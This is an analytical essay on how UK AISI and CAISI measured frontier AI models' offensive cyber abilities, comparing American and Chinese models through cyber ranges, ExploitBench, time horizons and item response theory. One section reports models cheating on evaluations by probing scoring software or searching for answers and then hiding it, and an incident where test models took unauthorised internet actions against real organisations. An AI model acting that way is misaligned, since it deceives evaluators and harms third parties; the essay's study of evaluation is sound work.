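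OpenAI had already put GPT-5.5 on general sale, with safeguards. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed this out in May in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), which relied on UK AISI's results for the comparison. Anthropic's restriction had therefore kept this level of ability scarce for only a few weeks. UK AISI thought the skill was a by-product of general improvements in reasoning, coding and working independently. If so, any country whose companies build a strong general model should expect it to be a capable attacker too, even if no one trained it for that.

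### Measuring progress in hours of human work

A success rate depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose. UK AISI also uses a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take.

UK AISI first estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then runs each model on all the tasks and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes. This is the time a human would need, so the model might finish such a task much faster or slower.

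To measure the pace of progress, UK AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date. If $H_0$ is the horizon at the start and $d$ is the doubling time in months, the horizon after $t$ months is

$$H(t)=H_0\,2^{t/d}.$$

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the doubling time $d$ was 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, appeared. Starting from 16 minutes, a year of growth reaches about 45 minutes under the old estimate and 94 under the new one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and UK AISI said it was unclear whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

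The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. METR, a research non-profit, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. But few experts had attempted UK AISI's longest tasks, and only six tasks would take a human eight hours or more. If those six happen to suit AI models, the longest time horizons are overestimated.

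UK AISI also gave each model only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget in the cyber ranges, and used a simple harness. It did this to compare old models with new ones. Without the token limit, recent models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a horizon. This setup makes the published horizons shorter than those a well-funded user could achieve.

The limit may also make progress look slower than it is. UK AISI found that recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so a small fixed budget holds them back more than it does older models. In a later post on computing budgets, UK AISI reported that raising the limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

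Even with the limit, the tasks were becoming too easy to measure these models' abilities. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once the limit was removed. The longest task would take a human 12 hours, so the test can't distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 200-hour one.

### Models that break the rules

A model can also get a high score by cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, UK AISI defined this as using a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task, such as looking for the answer online or probing the scoring software. All five models it examined tried this in some of their runs, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

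| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The automated monitor that flagged these cases may have missed others, so the true rates could be higher. More capable models did not cheat more often. UK AISI thought that how a company trains its models matters a great deal.

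These figures count attempts to cheat, but most of the concern is about cheating that succeeds unnoticed. UK AISI staff read the transcripts behind every capability result the institute publishes, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating remains in them. That is reassuring about the 73%, but outsiders have to take the institute's word for it. They also can't use the table to work out how wrong a score might be, because a low overall rate of cheating could still greatly affect the expert score if models cheat mainly on the hardest tasks, where honest solutions are scarce.

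The models did not reliably disclose cheating when asked, and they often left it out of their written reasoning. A company or government that publishes scores without checking transcripts may therefore unintentionally overstate a model's ability. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example.

In July 2026, models in 10 of 122 UK AISI test runs took unauthorised actions on the open internet that targeted real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions UK AISI counted. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. It stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no resulting real-world harm. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks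 in simulations* (2026) found that, in pre-release simulations, GPT-6 Astra behaved this way more often than earlier OpenAI models.

UK AISI responded with tighter network controls and monitoring during the runs. Cutting off the internet also prevents some kinds of cheating, which makes the scores easier to trust. But real attackers can use the internet, so a test without it may understate what they could do with the same model.

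### Zero Energy

By the autumn, UK AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that UK AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network had automated protection on its machines and followed many standard defensive practices. The abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the builders did not plant a way in, so a model had to find one that nobody had intended.

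UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reported that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault ended its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

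The following table applies the same Wilson calculation to the completed runs on all three ranges.

| Model | Range | Runs completed successfully | Compatible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
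| GPT-5.5, first figure | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The uncertainty is smaller for Zero Energy, and the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, is far too large to be due to chance. UK AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Success rates no longer separate the two newest models, but time and cost do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Slater, of the security company Armadin, had asked for this kind of measure when he complained about saturated benchmarks.

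Headlines tended to feature the best single run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, led with the run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that this compares building a test with passing it. Nobody has reported how long a team of human attackers would need to pass the test.

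A more serious weakness is that a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. The models had no passwords, but UK AISI said they had in effect started from a foothold inside the network. The successes are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from within, but weak evidence that they can get in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

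Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and cut off an intruder. The median run took more than 15 hours, which would give a competent team a good deal of time to react if it noticed the attack. Real companies' networks also tend to be larger, with cloud services, ordinary users and forgotten old machines, which give an attacker more to search through but also more ways in. The testers had also switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation.

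Thesis9, however, reported UK AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, a better harness or a skilled human directing the model could all improve them. The models also formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which had not happened before on UK AISI's ranges. This makes it harder to argue that they merely recalled known techniques, and it is probably the most important difference from April.

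UK AISI's results again supported a company's claim. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework, and Constantin reported that the results backed this rating. This time the test was closely related to the claim, because one of OpenAI's criteria for the rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. UK AISI tested a pre-release version from November 10 to 13 with its cyber safeguards off. OpenAI told The Guardian that it then released the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access.

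### What ministers did with the results

British ministers began using UK AISI's findings within days of the Mythos announcement. On April 15 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They cited UK AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model it had assessed. They used the finding to urge boards to discuss cyber risk, get a basic security certificate and sign up for the NCSC's free warnings.

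The ministers also wrote that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every 8 months before. A month later, UK AISI published a figure of 4.7 months. The ministers may have had a newer internal estimate, but if they rounded 4.7 down, the rounding matters, because doubling every 4 months implies eightfold growth in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months implies growth by a factor of about 5.9. More importantly, the ministers referred to capabilities in general, while UK AISI had measured the length of certain security tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

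The letter also didn't mention that the tests had no defenders. This hardly mattered for its intended readers, because the advice was sensible whether or not Mythos could successfully attack a well-defended network. But the omission would have misled a foreign ministry that used the letter to judge what the model could do to its own networks.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, described the same evaluation quite differently, writing in a letter to operators of essential services that Mythos was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. Both descriptions have some basis, since UK AISI had reported "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag tasks and "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks. But the two letters would give their readers different ideas of how far the technology had advanced.

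Ministers also used the threat to argue for building defences. At CYBERUK, the government's security conference, Jarvis asked AI companies to help create systems that find and fix flaws faster than people can. He called this a "generational endeavour", according to HT World's *AI companies urged to work with UK government on national cyber defence* (2026). On the day of the Zero Energy results, the NCSC published its own response, Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which was addressed to all organisations, not only those with sensitive networks. None of this measured British organisations' operational readiness.

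### What Britain gains as the tester

Every model in these tests came from an American company, so Britain could present the testing, but not the scores, as proof of its own strength in AI. Kendall and Jarvis called UK AISI "the most advanced capability of any government in the world" for understanding frontier AI.

The most direct benefit is learning early what new models can do. UK AISI used Mythos Preview when almost nobody outside Anthropic could, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release. It can also have developers' filters switched off, because companies treat it as a trusted testing partner. The NCSC can then base its advice on what the models do without safeguards, which is closer to what a hostile state could do with its own model.

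Testing also gives Britain a role in other countries' decisions about AI. In 2026 UK AISI announced closer work with its Australian counterpart, published a joint statement on AI safety with Germany and took part in a Seoul meeting of an international network for measuring advanced AI. This cooperation is evidence that other governments value British expertise, but not that they plan their defences around a score from The Last Ones.

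A foreign government has some reason to trust the scores. UK AISI doesn't sell models, it states the weaknesses of its tests in detail, and it would lose much of its influence if others caught it inflating a result. It also disclosed the embarrassing July incident. GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the activity took place, would have known about the incident anyway, which makes the disclosure weaker evidence of candour. But UK AISI published far more than it had to, including its own mistakes in setting up the test.

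UK AISI relies on Anthropic and OpenAI to give it access to their closed models voluntarily, so a company that disliked its results could refuse to take part next time. That gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. There is no sign that it has softened a result, but in these cases finding a model dangerous also publicised how capable it was. A result that embarrassed a company by showing its model was weak would better test the institute's independence. UK AISI does not need permission to test open-weight models, and in July 2026 it joined CAISI in assessing one of China's strongest, Kimi K3.

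## The US government's measurements of Chinese models

The US government tests both Chinese and American models and publishes the results as a comparison between the countries. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI, the federal testing body, to evaluate frontier models from China and assess the state of international AI competition. CAISI therefore estimates how many months China's best models are behind America's, and a foreign ministry can easily quote that estimate without the rest of the report.

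In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in its work. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) covered the report as a warning.

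Those cyber scores are now out of date. In NIST's table of seven models from that period, scores on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, ranged from 16.7% to 73.5%. By 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 94.1% in tests by Kassianik and colleagues, which left little room to separate the leading models. CAISI moved on to two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive.

### What ExploitBench and CTF-Archive score

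In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) objected that most benchmarks count a crash as a successful exploit, although the hard work starts after the crash. Their benchmark gives a model a vulnerable version of Chrome's V8 engine and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model then builds the most powerful exploit it can, and software checks which of 16 milestones, or "flags", it has reached. The flags fall into five tiers, and the table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model reached each tier on in at least one of three runs.

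| What the model achieved | Flags in tier | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 38 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Gained access to memory inside the engine's sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Gained access to memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Took control of the program | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

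The sandbox is a compartment meant to contain the damage when someone compromises the engine. The two Chinese models in the table, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, could usually reach the flawed code but rarely got further than triggering the flaw. CAISI later tested their successors.

CAISI reports a single number for ExploitBench, the percentage of available flags that a model captured. This makes weak models look closer to strong ones than they are. A model that only runs the flawed code for each of the 41 flaws scores 12.5% (2/16) if all 16 flags are available for each flaw. Lee and Brumley call this tier a floor because the model has the patch, which shows where the flaw is. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study that uses ExploitBench, avoids the problem by separately reporting the share of runs that reach the top two tiers.

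CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks that CAISI selected from pwn.college, a training site at Arizona State University. The site's open-source collection has more than 650 tasks from over a decade of competitions, according to *CTF Archive* (2025), a paper about the collection. A model may well have seen some of these tasks, or published solutions to them, during training. Memorisation could inflate the scores of American and Chinese models alike without changing the ranking, or it could help one model much more than another.

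### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, including in cyber tasks, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. These are some of the scores:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
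|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 57.2% | 38.1% | 40.7% | not available |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 65.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 32% (estimated) |
| PortBench (translating programs into other languages) | 41.7% | 80.1% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 43.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 92.9% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 90.4% |

GLM-5.2 is level with Opus 4.8 on science questions. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 2.7 times as much as GLM-5.2. A model that reaches the flawed code every time scores at least 12.5%. If both models did so, GLM-5.2 earned 8.9 points above that floor and Mythos Preview earned 44.7, about five times as many.

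*Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, cited security researchers with a higher opinion of GLM-5.2, who found it level with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios. This is compatible with CAISI's table because ExploitBench gives the model the flaw's location and scores what it builds from there. A model could therefore be excellent at finding bugs and still score poorly.

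UK AISI and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot AI released the model on July 16, and updated it on August 12. In the report, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step range, the leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, while Kimi K3 averaged 17 and GLM-5.2 averaged 11.

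Kimi K3 also completed the whole range in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, three months earlier. One success shows that Kimi K3 can complete the range, but one in ten is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Two accurate news headlines emphasised different results. The South China Morning Post's put Kimi K3 well behind its American rivals, while TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported the success.

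The gap between the Chinese and American models grew from 36 points in the first assessment, which compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, to 44 points in the second. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gave the more exact scores for the second assessment: 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the average of the top American models. The wider gap does not by itself show that China was falling further behind. Kimi K3 is a better model than GLM-5.2, and the gap grew because the testers compared it with a stronger set of American models, which they did not name.

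GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also changed, from 21.4% in CAISI's report to 24% in the joint one. CAISI gave a standard error of 0.9 points, so chance could just about explain the change if the second measurement was equally precise. A small difference in settings could also explain it, so a difference of two or three points on this benchmark means little.

### Putting mixed scores on one scale

GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive but scored far lower on ExploitBench. Averaging the two scores would not show which model is better, because the average depends on how hard each benchmark is. Averaging also fails when models were tested on different benchmarks, as is the case with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

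CAISI's solution is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A student who solves questions that most others miss gets a high ability estimate, even if that student sat a different paper, as long as the papers have enough questions or students in common. In CAISI's version the students are models. A model with ability $\theta_i$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta_j$ with probability

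$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}.$$

If two models attempt the same task and we divide one model's odds by the other's, the difficulty $\delta_j$ cancels out. The ratio depends only on the difference in ability, so it is the same for easy and hard tasks. This is what makes a single scale possible. CAISI stretches the scale so that a gap of 400 points means ten times the odds. For a gap of $D$ points,

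$$\frac{\text{odds of the stronger model}}{\text{odds of the weaker model}}=10^{D/400}.$$

A 400-point gap can mean a large or small difference in success rates, depending on the tasks. The weaker model's odds of solving a task are a tenth of the stronger model's. If the stronger model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1, so the weaker model's are 0.1, which is a probability of $0.1/1.1$, or about 9%. On an easier task that the stronger model solves 90% of the time, the odds are 9 and 0.9, and the weaker model succeeds about 47% of the time. On a task that the stronger model solves 99% of the time, the weaker one succeeds about 91% of the time.

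Readers often misread what a 400-point gap means. The chart caption in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says that it means a tenfold jump in the *probability* of solving a task. That is roughly true for tasks the weaker model almost never solves, but impossible for a task it solves 47% of the time, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on the overall scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high, so DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve a task around 7% of the time if GPT-5.5 solves it half the time.

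The method's main weakness is that it gives each model a single ability score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on this kind of measurement, lists multiple dimensions of ability among its caveats. If we treat each benchmark as one task, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by about 115 points on ExploitBench but trails it by about 40 on CTF-Archive. No single number for each model can reproduce both results. CAISI partly deals with this by fitting one scale for cyber tasks and another for all tasks together, but cyber tasks themselves seem to require more than one skill.

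Kimi K3's place on the cyber scale comes from ExploitBench alone, because the way the model was hosted limited what the testers could run. The joint assessment therefore gives it a wider margin of error than the other models. That margin covers chance within ExploitBench, but not the possibility that Kimi K3 is relatively better or worse at other kinds of cyber task.

### Reading a lag off the chart

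CAISI plots every model by release date and ability. A Chinese model's capability lag is the number of months between its release and the earlier release of an American model of the same ability. On cyber tasks, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts the time between these two releases at 4.3 months.

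CAISI also estimates the lag from trends. It fits a straight line through the models that set a new American record, starting with OpenAI's o1, and another through the models that set a new Chinese record. The horizontal distance between the lines is the typical lag. This estimate depends less on any one model, but a straight line smooths over sudden jumps like the one in April 2026.

The measured lag also depends on which abilities are included. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which gives an overall lag of six months, compared with four months in cyber. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI found a lag of about eight months across five equally weighted fields. Cyber was one of those fields and was represented by a single benchmark, so the eight-month figure is not a measure of China's lag in cyber capability.

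UK AISI measured the cyber lag separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than one country's models with another's, but both of its open models were Chinese and the closed models it matched them with were American. AISI ran the models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its cyber ranges.

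| Model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber scale | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model even when it was released. So the Chinese models were further behind on long tasks than on short ones. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also couldn't tell whether a stalled model lacked the security skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

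Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in July. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps in UK AISI's April results with the same token budget. This rough comparison suggests a lag of about five months on this cyber range, which is within UK AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months.

All these lags are retrospective. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had been out for about two months, and GLM-5.2 did not match either of them in CAISI's tests. It was still unknown how long Chinese companies would need to catch up with those two, and UK AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump. CAISI had to revisit the question by September 17, when it published an assessment of GLM-5.3 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*).

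Measuring the lag by release dates can also make it inaccurate. A company may finish a model months before releasing it, or never release it. If American companies hold back their best models longer than Chinese companies do, the published lag will be shorter than the real one.

### How much four months matters

A lag in months does not show how much weaker a model is. That depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If ability doubles every $d$ months, a lag of $L$ months means that the leader is ahead by a factor of

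$$2^{L/d}.$$

UK AISI has published two estimates of the doubling time for models' time horizons, its measure of ability, first 8 months and then 4.7. The leading model's time horizon is therefore longer than that of a model four months behind by a factor of $2^{4/8}\approx1.4$ under the first estimate and $2^{4/4.7}\approx1.8$ under the second. If the leading model can handle a task that takes a person ten hours, the model behind it can handle one of about seven hours or five and a half, respectively.

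| Lag | Leader's advantage if ability doubles every 8 months | If it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 10 months | 2.4 times | 4.4 times |

UK AISI reported that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. Whether the Chinese models were catching up with the American ones in ability depends on how fast ability was growing. If it doubled every 4.7 months throughout, they were, because the leaders' advantage shrank from 2.4–4.4 times to 1.8–2.8 times. But if the doubling time fell from 8 months in 2025 to 4.7 months in 2026, the advantage did not shrink, going from 1.7–2.4 times to 1.8–2.8 times. UK AISI's 4.7-month estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, which favours steady doubling, though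 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

A lower price can offset part of a model's lag, because a user who can check results automatically could spend the savings on more attempts or on searching more code. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and the equivalent of $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The difference between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro was far larger, at $12.50 against $0.28.

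UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Organisations with access to the best closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws in their systems before anyone can download a model of similar ability and strip out its safeguards. Four months is enough to patch a web browser, but probably not enough for a hospital that first has to find out which of its machines contain the flawed code.

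The lag is also a poor measure of what each country can use. Once Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights, an American agency or a Brazilian bank can run the model as freely as a Chinese ministry can. Mythos Preview was available only to users Anthropic selected. CAISI's chart compares countries by the models their companies built, so a government that wants to know what its rivals can use also needs to check who has access to each model.

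### CAISI as an interested party

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win. In the announcement of the 2025 DeepSeek report, Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", a statement that also promotes American AI. A reader in Beijing, or in a country choosing between American and Chinese suppliers, has good reason to check CAISI's measurements for bias.

CAISI's most suspicious-looking choice was to run the American models (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) without their developers' external filters, which ordinary customers cannot remove. It left in place the refusals that developers train into the models, both Chinese and American. GLM-5.2 had no external filters to remove when CAISI ran it on its own servers, and in a separate test it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks. The comparison therefore seems a fair measure of what each model can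 do, but it is not a fair guide to what a foreign customer would get, because that customer would use an American model with its filters on.

The harness could also have favoured one side. CAISI ran ExploitBench with "nudges", automatic messages that tell a model to keep going when it stalls or stops early. Lee and Brumley had kept nudges out of their main results because their effect varies so much between models. With nudges, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained access to memory inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 16 to 8, Kimi K2.6's rose from 0 to 3, and GLM-5.1's stayed at 3. CAISI's settings may therefore have inflated GPT-5.5's result somewhat. They can't explain the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, because nudges hardly changed Mythos Preview's result on the same measure, from 35 to 37.

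The 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive calls for more caution than the rest of the table, because CAISI gave the model only some of the 285 tasks and used item response theory to estimate its score on the full set. The estimate is good only if the same tasks are hard for DeepSeek V4 Pro as for other models. This figure was also the only cyber result in the May evaluation. CAISI marked it as an estimate both times it printed the number but gave no margin of error, and people tend to drop asterisks when they copy tables into briefings. The estimate has little bearing on GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested on the benchmark directly.

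The joint assessment of Kimi K3 doesn't name the "most cyber-capable" American models in its comparison. Outsiders can't tell whether the 28.5 steps came from products on general sale or from models that only a few people could use. There may be a good reason to withhold the names, but doing so makes the American side of the comparison much harder to check.

However, CAISI publishes details that a propagandist would leave out, including its formula, token budgets and harness. It also committed to its set of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results. Its statistical methods are not unusual. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes several research groups that use similar methods, including one that combined around 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. NIST has published guidance on such statistical models (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026).

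CAISI also checked that it was running the Chinese models properly. A tester can easily weaken an open-weight model by accident, for example by choosing the wrong settings or compressing it too much. CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommends and a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai appears to serve to customers. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science benchmark and a mathematics contest, and DeepSeek's score on the science benchmark. These checks rule out a badly broken setup, but they are weaker evidence that the models performed at their best in long cyber tasks, where the harness matters more. UK AISI thought its own similar tests slightly underestimated open-weight models for that reason.

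Some of CAISI's findings were unwelcome to American companies. In 2025 it had reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In July it found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the American frontier in cyber tasks than in general ability. The tone also changed, from "American AI dominates" to "probably the most capable open-weight AI model", although the first phrase came from a politician's statement and the second from a technical report.

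The best evidence for the GLM-5.2 result is that UK AISI also matched the model to Opus 4.6, using its own set of short tasks. UK AISI is not neutral, since it works with CAISI and relies on American companies for access to their models. Still, a British institute has little to gain from making a Chinese model look exactly four months behind, and a mistake in CAISI's harness or choice of benchmarks would not carry over to different tasks. The two results could both be wrong only if the tests share a weakness, such as a setup that suits American models better. Correcting for that could change the estimated lag by a month or two, but it is unlikely to show that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos Preview at building exploits.

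China could check CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 but not its score for Mythos Preview. ExploitBench is public and Z.ai has GLM-5.2, so Z.ai's engineers could rerun the test and publish a higher score if CAISI's was too low. To rerun it on Mythos Preview, they would need Anthropic to give them the model with its filters off. Z.ai had published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2, so at that point CAISI had no Chinese claim to contradict.

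## Chinese companies' claims to match Mythos

On June 24, 2026, eight days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the Beijing security company 360 announced a system for finding software flaws and said it matched Anthropic's Mythos. In August Z.ai compared its next model, GLM-5.3, with the leading American models. In November Chinese state media reported a near-perfect benchmark score for a system from China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms operator. The quality of the evidence varies a lot. 360 offered counts of flaws, Z.ai published a table of scores and then the model's weights, and the only evidence for China Mobile's claim is a single percentage.

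### 360 and Tulongfeng

360 had been promoting its AI since the spring. In April, Insurance Journal (2026) reported company statements that AI had become "the core engine of vulnerability discovery". According to SecurityWeek, 360 credited its system with about half of the flaws it identified at the Tianfu Cup, a major Chinese hacking contest, where the company came first. By then the system had found nearly 1,000 flaws in total. Gu (古, 2026) reported on the Chinese news site Huanqiu that China's national vulnerability databases and the affected software makers had confirmed more than 50 of them as high-risk.

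By June the system was called Tulongfeng and had a companion, Yitianzhen, for automated defence and incident response. Quartz (2026) reported that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, and that Reuters could not verify the claims. The confirmed flaws are about 3% of the total. The rest may include real flaws that officials had not yet examined or had judged minor, but may also include many false alarms. Without knowing the mix, a reader can treat the 3,432 only as 360's own count of findings.

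Better evidence comes from three old flaws in Microsoft products. CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports that 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, said the system had automatically found a Windows flaw that had gone unnoticed for five years, an Office flaw that had lasted eight and an Excel flaw that had lasted ten, and that Microsoft had acknowledged all three. Microsoft has no reason to favour 360, so its acknowledgement is good evidence that the flaws are real. It is much weaker evidence that the system found them automatically, because Microsoft cannot see how much of the work 360's human experts did.

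Showing that Tulongfeng matches Mythos would require running both on the same software. 360 could not do this because Anthropic had not given Chinese organisations access to Mythos. But it could have let an independent tester run Tulongfeng on unseen tasks without revealing any secret flaws. Instead, 360 offered the system first to selected Chinese companies, including makers of operating systems and chips.

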